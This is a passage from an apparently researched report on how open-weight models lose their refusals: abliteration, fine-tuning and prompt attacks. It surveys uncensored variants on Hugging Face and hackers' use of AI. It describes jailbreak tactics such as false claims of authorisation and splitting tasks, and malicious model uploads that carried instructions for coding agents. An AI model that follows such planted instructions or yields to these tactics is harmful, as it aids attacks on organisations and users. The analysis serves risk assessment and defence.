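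How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. But human experts are better than novices at finding and using such documents, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same may be true of models. If so, a model that knows no virology would be a worse research assistant even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

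Filtering doesn't make adversarial prompts useful again either, because a prompt can bring out only what the model knows or what the prompt itself supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues tried universal GCG prompts on their models, the filtered models resisted them better on average than those with circuit breaking. An attacker who wants the missing knowledge would do better to train the model on it or paste in a document that contains it.

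### Where filtering fails

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

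This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filters caught, including many harmless documents. The comparison with o4-mini is also rough, since the two models probably differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering depend heavily on how developers do it, and that model cards seldom give enough detail to tell why it worked or failed.

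Filtering seems to help only with certain kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because scientific facts are precise and appear in only a few documents, whereas being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no special knowledge. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely on refusals to prevent harassment, fraud and propaganda, even though refusals are easier to undo than data filtering.

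Some researchers hope to make refusals harder to remove by building them into pretraining. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested small models trained with different combinations of four measures: removing unsafe text, rewriting some of it as educational material, labelling harmful passages, and adding example refusals. The model with all four refused nearly as many harmful requests after abliteration as before, while models with only some of them often lost many of their refusals.

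This result is hopeful, but the test used only 50 harmful requests and one simple recipe for abliteration. The recipe also failed to remove any refusals from Qwen3, an ordinary chat model. Young's searches removed most refusals from newer Qwen models, so Agnihotri and colleagues' recipe may have been too weak to settle the question. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found large increases in harmful answers when it applied refusal removal and prefilling to a model of the same size that had also gone through safety pretraining.

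For refusals, tampering keeps its advantage over prompts, and there is no sign yet of a defence that would remove it. Developers can make tampering considerably harder when the target is specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can do more than that, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo all of them.

### Testing the model that attackers will use

If people can remove a model's refusals within minutes, a developer who tests only the original model learns little about the model attackers will use. Wallace and colleagues found an extreme example when they tested gpt-oss on open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts score about 20 per cent on this test. The released version scored zero because it refused every question, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the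 same effect, the safety gap, on a larger scale.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that tests before release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model. The company's safety advisory group reviewed the results for the modified versions before the release. Few other developers appear to do this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, including gpt-oss. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss's reported tests of tampering. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

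In such a test, the developer has to remove the refusals and then find out how much capability further training could add, which depends on the subject. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, and its performance barely improved. It had not been refusing these tasks before the training, and it failed mostly for general reasons, such as poor time management or stopping too early. None of the models they tested could break into a simulated network without hints. In biology, by contrast, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and from training the model to use a web browser.

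These tests had gaps. The training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests also omitted abliteration, although it would hardly have changed the results because so few refusals were left. But the choice of attack is critical for a developer who relies on a tamper-resistant safeguard. The failures of RepNoise, TAR and SEAM suggest that such a developer should repeat each attack several times, vary its settings, and include abliteration and prefilling as well as fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly calls for tests at the level of prompts, activations and weights before release.

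A good test result also becomes less reliable over time. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning or longer reasoning can make a model much more capable than advertised. Anyone with the weights can also apply techniques invented after the developer ran the tests.

Finally, the developer has to decide what to compare the modified model with. OpenAI gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss, and the fine-tuned version was at most slightly ahead of the best competing model. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

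They also warn against relying on this comparison alone. If every developer asks only whether a new model is much more dangerous than the best one already available, a series of small steps could take open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release seeming significant.

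## How widely uncensored variants circulate

Someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals can usually download one instead of attacking a model themselves. People have published thousands of uncensored variants, which are copies they deliberately modified to remove refusals. Most are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. Three studies have counted these variants, and their totals range from 3,471 to 11,598, mainly because they counted different things.

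### Three counts

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and added all the repositories of 15 prolific producers. (A repository is a single upload, usually of one model.) GPT-5 then classified 30 per cent of the 17,727 candidates as irrelevant and sorted the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (which blend the weights of several models) and 178 datasets.

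Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models up to July 2025. They collected 17,104 language models and linked each one to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled some of the models and datasets from their descriptions, then trained a neural network to label the rest from the links. The network can class a model as uncensored even if its description gives no sign of it, for example if its creator trained it on a dataset of harmful answers.

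In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted 8,608 repositories up to September 2025 whose names, tags or descriptions contained keywords such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "roleplay". Sokhansanj excluded models that don't generate text but did not check whether each remaining model had lost its refusals.

| Study | Latest data | How it identified models | Total | Compressed copies |
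|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords, then GPT-5 | 3,471 | 8,164, counted separately |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Links between models and datasets | 11,598 | 8,647, included |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 | About half of the total |

Most of the gap between the lowest and highest totals comes from whether compressed copies are counted. Lin and colleagues found 2,951 models without copies and 11,598 with them. The nearest equivalents from 10a Labs are 4,018 (originals plus merges) and 12,182. The two studies therefore agree fairly well, although they cover different periods and define "uncensored" differently.

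10a Labs counted models that someone had changed to remove their safeguards. Lin and colleagues counted any model without adequate safeguards, including models that never had any. Their list can therefore include a developer's base model, which has had pretraining but no safety training, even though nobody has attacked it. Sokhansanj's keywords could also match a role-playing model that still refuses harmful requests as often as the original model did.

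The classifiers may have made mistakes too. Lin and colleagues' network correctly classified 99 per cent of the models with known labels, but these were probably easy cases. The uncensored models were mostly tagged as uncensored or listed in a directory of such models, and the others came from organisations that described their safety training. 10a Labs did not compare GPT-5's classifications with human judgements, so nobody knows how many models it misclassified.

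Tests of actual behaviour cover only a small fraction of the models. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 models that their method had classed as uncensored. The models answered 69 per cent of the requests without refusing, compared with 23 per cent for 22 models with safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on 50 requests. On average, they complied with 80.0 per cent, compared with 19.2 per cent for five unmodified models. 10a Labs report 74.1 per cent, citing an earlier preprint of the same study. Sokhansanj chose the 20 to represent the main model families, favouring large and recent models, so the average may not hold for all 8,608. But both tests suggest that published uncensored variants typically still refuse a substantial minority of harmful requests.

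More recent counts rely on how uploaders label their models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July, using a slightly wider set of labels. These counts miss models whose uploaders don't label them as modified, and they can include many copies of the same model.

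Even the larger totals are a very small share of the models on Hugging Face. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted were about 0.4 per cent of the more than two million models hosted there at the time.

### What download figures show

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model. A few models account for most of the downloads, so the average overstates how popular the typical model is.

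The average reported by Lin and colleagues, about 15,400 downloads across 11,598 models, implies a total of about 179 million. The ten most downloaded models account for 85 million, or 47 per cent, and without them the average drops to about 8,100. Lin and colleagues also say that 25 models had more than a million downloads each. Those 25 must total at least 100 million, so the other 11,573 average at most about 6,900. Only 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so at least 92 per cent were below the reported average.

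The ten most popular models are also mostly ordinary releases by their developers. A base model from Mistral AI comes first, with 20 million downloads. People download base models for many kinds of research and commercial work, so these figures are very weak evidence of demand for models without safeguards.

Sokhansanj's figures are probably a better guide because the keywords match models that people describe as modified. Together, these models had 43.1 million downloads. Download figures were missing for 837 repositories, and the rest averaged about 5,500 each. Five accounts received 61 per cent of the downloads, and 20 accounts received 86 per cent. For comparison, one ordinary chat model, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, had 38.4 million downloads.

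None of these figures measures how many people use the models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and someone who runs a model on a freshly rented computer each day may download it every time, which would add about 30 downloads in a month. But a company could download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can pass files on or get them from other sites. Download counts can therefore overstate or understate use, and there is no obvious way to correct them.

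### Producers and copiers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model and at least 1,011 that had published compressed copies. Only 24 per cent of the producers also made copies. Copying is much more concentrated than production. While 61 per cent of producers published a single model, three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and one of them made 36 per cent. That account takes requests from users and has automated part of the work. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and copiers coordinate explicitly.

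Most copiers quantise the model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 8 billion weights, the most common size in Sokhansanj's data, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many laptops. Copiers also quantise ordinary models, and for at least one of the three largest accounts, uncensored models are only a small part of a much larger output.

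There are 2.4 compressed copies per original on average, but one producer's models raise that figure. Other people made about 1,800 copies of that producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average about 1.9 copies, and many may have none.

The share of downloads that goes to compressed copies is unclear. Sokhansanj estimates that they received only 10 per cent of downloads, even though they made up nearly half of the repositories. This download estimate is probably too low, because it relies on incomplete descriptions of the files. In the same data, the largest account publishing compressed copies had 21.5 per cent of all downloads.

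### Why removing a model achieves little

If Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model, copies in other people's accounts stay up. Suppose a model exists in three repositories and the platform has an 80 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it deletes all three is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, so there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one copy remains on the site.

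Copies also spread to other sites. Lin and colleagues found 33 per cent of their uncensored models on at least one of five other platforms. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, describes five uploads that concealed malware, two of which their uploader had advertised as uncensored. Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but a copy of one was still available from another site.

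After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies of models. 10a Labs says those models persist as copies elsewhere. This is plausible, because the originals came from other accounts and other copiers often copy the same models, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the 936 it could still find.

Deletion can remove a lot of material, at least for a while. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* covers a similar case from 2025 involving image generators. Another platform had deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people, and users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. This is strong evidence that deleted models come back. Still, up to nine-tenths of them had not reappeared on that site, though some may have been uploaded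 elsewhere.

Hugging Face could also look for copies of a model it has banned instead of deleting one repository at a time. Most uploaders name the model they started from, and Lin and colleagues used this information to trace thousands of relationships automatically. 10a Labs point out that acting against a few large copiers would affect availability more than acting against producers, but would also affect both commercial services and community projects, regardless of intent.

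Even with better enforcement, the platform couldn't delete files from people's own computers, and anyone could still download the developer's original model and remove its refusals within minutes or hours. Enforcement therefore mainly affects people who lack the skill or patience to do that, but it could still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that free distribution creates obvious risks, even though determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves.

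### How automation changed the supply

Until late 2025, abliterating a model required knowing how to load its weights, find the refusal direction and subtract it. A developer then released a free tool that does all of this with a single command. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that. The tool accounted for none of October's models, 132 of November's (55.5 per cent) and 54 per cent of those published in early 2026.

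The tool probably caused much of this increase. A gradual trend can't easily explain 132 extra models in the tool's first month, and Sokhansanj had seen growth slowing in the months before September 2025. The tool didn't simply replace older methods, which still produced about 106 models that November.

But comparing 89 a month before the release with 338 after it exaggerates the tool's effect. If the tool made 54 per cent of the 338, other methods made about 155 a month, still well above the earlier average. That average covers almost two years, so the rate just before the release was probably higher than 89. Also, 10a Labs could count only repositories that still existed when they searched, so if people had already deleted some older models, the earlier months would look quieter than they were.

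A rise in the number of models doesn't imply an equal rise in demand. Once a tool can remove refusals with one command, a hobbyist can apply it to every new release. One producer covered 72 base models in 79 days. Users of the tool published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. The number of producers also grew, from roughly 640 to 1,055, so the tool brought in new people as well as making existing producers faster.

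Producers seem to modify whatever capable models are available. In early 2024, 1 per cent of new uncensored models were based on Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55 per cent, and since then it has stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs attribute the change mainly to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese ones. If they are right, any popular open-weight model is likely to have uncensored variants, wherever it was developed.

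### Is fine-tuning still the usual method?

Until about the middle of 2025, fine-tuning was a more common way than abliteration to make an original uncensored model. Lin and colleagues found 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning and 548 made by abliteration. Of the 562 trained models whose creators described the technique, 523 were made with LoRA or a similar method, and the other 39 were made by training every weight.

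Abliteration has since become the majority method among newly published models. The automated tool performs abliteration, so its 54 per cent share in early 2026 is enough for a majority even without counting people who used other abliteration software. NPR reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, similarly found that abliterated models now outnumber those made by other methods on Hugging Face.

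10a Labs' figures can't establish which method was more common over its whole four-and-a-half-month period, because 21 per cent of the 3,471 originals came with no information about the method. If the tool's 54 per cent share held throughout, it produced roughly 820 models, or 24 per cent of the originals. Another 17 per cent were abliterated with software that 10a Labs could not identify. Together these make about 41 per cent, not counting models made with older abliteration software that 10a Labs could identify.

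The claim that people usually remove refusals by fine-tuning is therefore out of date for published models, though it may still be true of private use. A company or criminal group that fine-tunes a model for its own use has no reason to publish it, so no survey of Hugging Face would find it. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) reports that several companies that test security by simulating attacks told TechCrunch they don't routinely use abliterated models and prefer to fine-tune open-weight ones.

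The popularity of fine-tuning and abliteration doesn't show which works better. In Lin and colleagues' tests, 12 models made by training or fine-tuning answered 78 per cent of harmful requests without a refusal, and 12 abliterated models answered 68 per cent. The samples are small and the models had different starting points. Some producers use both methods, and several of the most compliant models that Sokhansanj tested were abliterated and then fine-tuned.

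The shift makes little difference to the argument against white-box prompts, because fine-tuning and abliteration both change the model. The surveys show that an attacker can download an already modified model, which takes less effort than any of the attacks compared so far. They don't show that adversarial prompts are rare, because they count only published models, and someone who runs GCG at home publishes nothing.

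### What Hugging Face allows

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Lin and colleagues say that publishing uncensored variants violates this policy, but Stokel-Walker notes that a model whose safeguards have been removed wasn't necessarily designed for the prohibited purposes.

Hugging Face can restrict a model case by case, even if the model doesn't clearly fall into a prohibited category, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas' annotated archive of the policy. The clause that allows this gives no criteria for such decisions.

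Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page says that users can report a repository for ethical or legal reasons, and that a report opens a public discussion. Lin and colleagues say that the company acts on uncensored models only after users report them. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the company says it removes models that break its rules, but that users have reportedly uploaded models that can generate harmful material.

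The boundary between the uncensored models that Hugging Face allows and those it removes is unclear. In October 2026, the company took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber operations. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In November, the same uploader still had another abliterated version on the site, described as refusing only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders that were openly advertised for offensive uses, including one whose creators said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

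A single unexplained decision is weak evidence, but it suggests that an uploader's description of a model can matter more than the model's behavior. If so, producers can avoid removal by choosing a more neutral name, which would make the models slightly harder to find and label-based counts less reliable.

Lin and colleagues found a "Not For All Audiences" label on 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models they studied, and they say Hugging Face had flagged these models as violating its policy. But anyone can add the label to the description of their own model, and Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes it as a way to help people avoid violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. The figure therefore measures how many repositories warn about their content, rather than how many broke the rules.

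Researchers and developers disagree about whether the company should do more. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that AI models are tools much like search engines, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable. The developer is also working to keep the tool available in case platforms start removing abliterated models. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits don't justify the risks (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Andrew Arditi, whose work established the method, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

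### Paid services

Modified models are easy to download, but large ones are hard to run. In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the size that suits home computers. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, and companies have begun to sell access to uncensored versions of them.

On 31 August 2026 a start-up in Palo Alto launched an uncensored model based on GLM-5.3. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company promotes its product as AI that doesn't say no, for offensive security work and testing AI agents. Customers use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it, according to SC Media. One of the founders said defenders need to be able to imitate attackers to keep up with them. In October, Wright (2026) reported in Gizmodo that the company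 had released a cheaper version.

The company removed the refusals by abliteration. Z.ai's licence allows people to modify GLM-5.3 and sell access to the result, so Pixel Magazine describes the business as an aggressive use of the existing rules rather than a way around them. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports that US federal policy doesn't require developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary framework for testing new models before release didn't cover open-source ones.

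Customers may not always need the modified version. According to Pixel Magazine, the research organisation SaferAI found that the unmodified GLM-5.2, the previous release, refused none of the tasks in its offensive security tests. Counts of uncensored variants leave out unmodified models with weak safeguards, which can be just as compliant.

Another company's service shows how closely commercial and hobbyist production are connected. According to 10a Labs, it sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The company commissioned a hobbyist to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and other people then published 73 compressed copies. It charges as little as $0.20 per million input tokens for its uncensored models, a rate at which processing a long novel would cost a few cents.

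Such services used to be rare. When Sokhansanj checked a large marketplace for model access in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. No comparable count exists for late 2026, and none of the reports includes customer numbers for the new services.

Pixel Magazine points out that hosted models make misuse easier for people without technical skill or hardware, because they need only a credit card. But hosting also restores some of the control that developers lose when they publish weights. The Palo Alto company's service still won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to 商傳媒. A host can also keep records, block a customer or add filters later.

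## What uncensored variants are used for

Much of the visible use of uncensored variants is general chat and sexual role-play. Some criminals use modified models, but many of the hackers in recent threat reports used hosted ones. The evidence comes from criminal investigations and from software that people have built on the variants, which show more about use than the number of variants on Hugging Face does.

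### Applications built on uncensored models

10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model or recommend one. A language model classed 411 of them (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing other content that depends on missing safeguards. It classed the remaining 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

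Nobody checked these classifications by hand, so the true share could be quite different. If the classifier recognised 90 per cent of the malicious applications and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, about 19 per cent are really malicious. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent instead, the figure drops to 7 per cent. If it recognised only 60 per cent of the malicious applications and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, the figure rises to 36 per cent.

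General-purpose chatbots are the most common type of application (37 per cent), followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing software (16 per cent each). Only nine of the 1,643 applications are dedicated malware generators. Every application was classified as either malicious or ambiguous, so even a program that just summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it uses an uncensored model.

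10a Labs justifies this by saying that removing the safeguards is a deliberate choice. That is true of the person who modified the model, but not necessarily of a programmer who uses it. One family of uncensored models powers 30 per cent of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to a popular download service offering these models by default and to the fact that anyone can install them with one command. Some programmers may therefore have chosen them for convenience.

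Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications. Two security professionals reviewed by hand the code of 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models. They judged 14 (6 per cent) to be malicious, all of which were for sexual or offensive role-play and stories, and considered most of the others benign. Lin and colleagues had searched only for the names of models, whereas 10a Labs also searched for terms describing applications, which may have turned up more hacking tools.

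Few of these applications seem to be popular. The 1,643 that 10a Labs found had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. (GitHub users star projects to bookmark the ones they like.) One developer's hacking assistant had 201 stars, and the same developer's malware generator had 25. Stars are a poor measure of harm, though, because one capable criminal can do a lot of damage with a program that nobody else uses.

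New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the automated abliteration tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to easier installation. If 10a Labs is right, making models easier to install affects use more than publishing additional variants does.

### Lawful reasons to remove refusals

People who defend uncensored models say that they are useful for fiction, security testing and research, and for avoiding refusals of harmless requests. The uploaders' own descriptions give some idea of the demand. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their 11,598 models for keywords, and a model could match several of these purposes:

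| Purpose in the description | Models | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44 |
| Sexual or other adult role-play | 3,446 | 30 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20 |
| Violent content | 832 | 7 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3 |

Adult fiction, which is lawful in many countries, appears in uploaders' descriptions of uncensored variants far more often than hacking does. But the descriptions show only what uploaders expected people to want. Someone could use a model advertised for storytelling to write phishing emails.

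The medical and coding models are some evidence that people want to avoid needless refusals. Lin and colleagues note that models are more likely to refuse questions in these fields because the questions involve sensitive knowledge. A nurse, for example, has a good reason to ask what dose of a drug is fatal. The developer of the automated tool told Stokel-Walker that abliteration just "turns a model into an answering machine".

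Research use is easier to document. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3 and found that the modified model complied with every harmful request in a set of tests. OpenAI had done something similar with gpt-oss. Both companies modified the models themselves, so this kind of research doesn't depend on public copies, although smaller groups can save time by downloading them.

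Security testing is a plausible use, but the evidence is mixed. Some security companies prefer to fine-tune models themselves, and an unmodified model may refuse so little that they don't need an uncensored variant. Lawful tools are also hard to separate from criminal ones, because software that finds weaknesses in a company's own network can find them in anyone else's. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using software originally designed to help defenders simulate attacks.

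### Services for criminals

*Malla* (2024) was the earliest systematic study of AI services for criminals. According to a later paper by Lin and colleagues, it examined 212 real cases and identified eight underlying models. The services wrote phishing emails, built phishing websites and generated code to exploit security flaws. Some ran on uncensored models, while others used jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards.

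For the 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users recommended models or explained how to set up a private alternative to the paid services.

Sellers claimed that some of the advertised services ran on GPT-J, an early base model that never had any safeguards to remove. Other adverts don't name the model, so a search for model names would miss them. Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* describes an underground service advertised as uncensored. Such a service could run on modified weights, a base model or a jailbroken hosted model, and customers might not be able to tell which.

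Lin and colleagues also identified the models behind 52 public websites that offered uncensored AI. They classed 43 of the sites as malicious. Ten of those offered help with hacking or malicious code, and the other 33 counted as malicious because of sexual role-play or stories. The researchers had searched two directories of erotic chatbots as well as general ones, so they were bound to find many sites of this kind.

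The "malicious" label therefore covers material as different as descriptions of child sexual abuse and fiction about consenting adults, so the totals don't show how much serious abuse takes place. Journalists reported that some prompts on one role-play service, which had more than 14,000 active users, described child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such prompts and has begun to remove them.

Criminals also exploit the demand for uncensored models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes the five uploads that concealed malware. Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a harmful script. The victims were the people who downloaded the models, and the attackers did not care whether the models refused harmful requests.

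### Which models hackers used

Most of what is known about hackers' use of AI comes from companies that examine abuse of their own services and from security firms that obtain hackers' files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* summarises a case Anthropic disclosed separately, in which a China-aligned group used Claude against about 30 targets.

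*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Cisco's security researchers collected from hackers' computers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a WIRED article about groups that the security company CrowdStrike could study because they had left their servers open. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026) describes a lone operator in Taiwan.

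| Source | Models that the hackers used |
|---|---|
| OSS Malta | Hosted Claude, misled by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks |
| Anthropic | Hosted Claude |
| Biasini | Hosted coding tools and chatbots |
| Bot Mutiny | Mostly Claude, with some open-weight DeepSeek models, often misled by claims of authorised testing |
| Acronis | Hosted models for building infrastructure, local abliterated models for attacks |
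| Martin | Cheap open models and illegally resold access |

Hosted models appear so often in the table partly because of where investigators looked. Anthropic can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, and Biasini's analysis covers only cloud services, so the table can't show what share of hackers use modified models.

The Acronis case is the clearest example of a hacker using modified weights. The operator ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, and Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Chinese open models also refused, and their replies included lectures about the law.

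The operator then switched to abliterated models on local hardware, as the argument against white-box prompts predicts. But these models worked less well than the commercial ones. They were short of computing power, made many mistakes and skipped a military base because they classified it as outside their instructions.

CrowdStrike's four groups instead often got help by telling the models they were doing authorised security testing. This suggests that the models still had their refusals, since an abliterated model wouldn't need persuading. One of the groups compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. The commercial models in the Acronis case had asked for proof of authorisation, and Acronis doesn't know whether a forged letter would have worked.

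In the warning that Martin reports, issued on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It mainly blamed the wide availability of hacking software that attackers can combine with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal resellers. In Martin's account, the NCSC doesn't distinguish modified open models from unmodified ones, so the warning is evidence that open weights help attackers, but not that uncensored variants do.

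### Signs of gradient-optimised prompts

Where these accounts explain how hackers got past refusals, the hackers falsely claimed authorisation, split a task into harmless-looking parts, or used an abliterated model. None of these methods requires gradients, which fits the earlier finding that attackers can usually do without them, even against other people's systems.

A lack of reported cases would be only moderate evidence that criminals don't use GCG. A company that hosts a model should notice GCG's garbled suffixes if it checks its logs. Newer methods produce more natural-looking prompts, which would be harder to recognise, and an investigator who found one might be unable to tell that it came from a gradient search. If the model runs on a private computer, nobody but the attacker would normally see the prompt.

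The number of well-documented cases is also small. If 30 per cent of hacking groups used gradient-optimised prompts and investigators always recognised them, there would still be a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) that five randomly chosen cases included none. The four CrowdStrike groups and the Acronis operator would therefore be too few to rule out fairly common use, even if their complete logs contained no such prompts. They aren't a random sample either, since CrowdStrike could study its four groups only because they had failed to secure their servers.

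The incident reports only slightly support the claim that criminals have little use for gradient search. The measured costs and success rates of the different attacks are probably better evidence for it.

### What uncensored variants add to the risk

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Judging what uncensored variants add requires a comparison with what the offender would have done without them. The offender might have done the work by hand, but might also have tricked a hosted model, bought stolen access or used an open model that rarely refuses.

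In Lin and colleagues' tests, uncensored models answered 89 per cent of requests for malware without refusing, compared with 30 per cent for models with safeguards, which gives a rough idea of how much the modification matters. If an offender could reword a refused request and each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. Still, for a patient person with a few questions, an uncensored variant may do more to save time than to make new things possible.

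Refusals are probably a bigger obstacle when attacks are automated. An agent that works through hundreds of targets overnight may stall whenever the model refuses, because nobody is there to reword the request. This may be why the operator in the Acronis case accepted worse models. The uncensored variants seem to have helped the operator, but how much is uncertain, because a forged letter might have got better help from a hosted model.

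The British assessments suggest that AI so far mainly makes familiar attacks faster and easier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. According to Martin, the NCSC said in its November warning that the hacking software gave typical attackers no new capability, and that ordinary security measures could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. An organisation that has neglected those measures could still suffer an attack that would previously have taken too much effort to be worthwhile.

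More people may also be able to carry out cyberattacks. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected AI tools to give a wider range of state and non-state actors the ability to break into computer systems. Anthropic found that attackers no longer need to be among the most technically sophisticated to work across all the stages of a cyberattack. That finding is based on abuse of hosted models, so it shows what capable AI can add, but not how much of that help an attacker could get from an uncensored variant.

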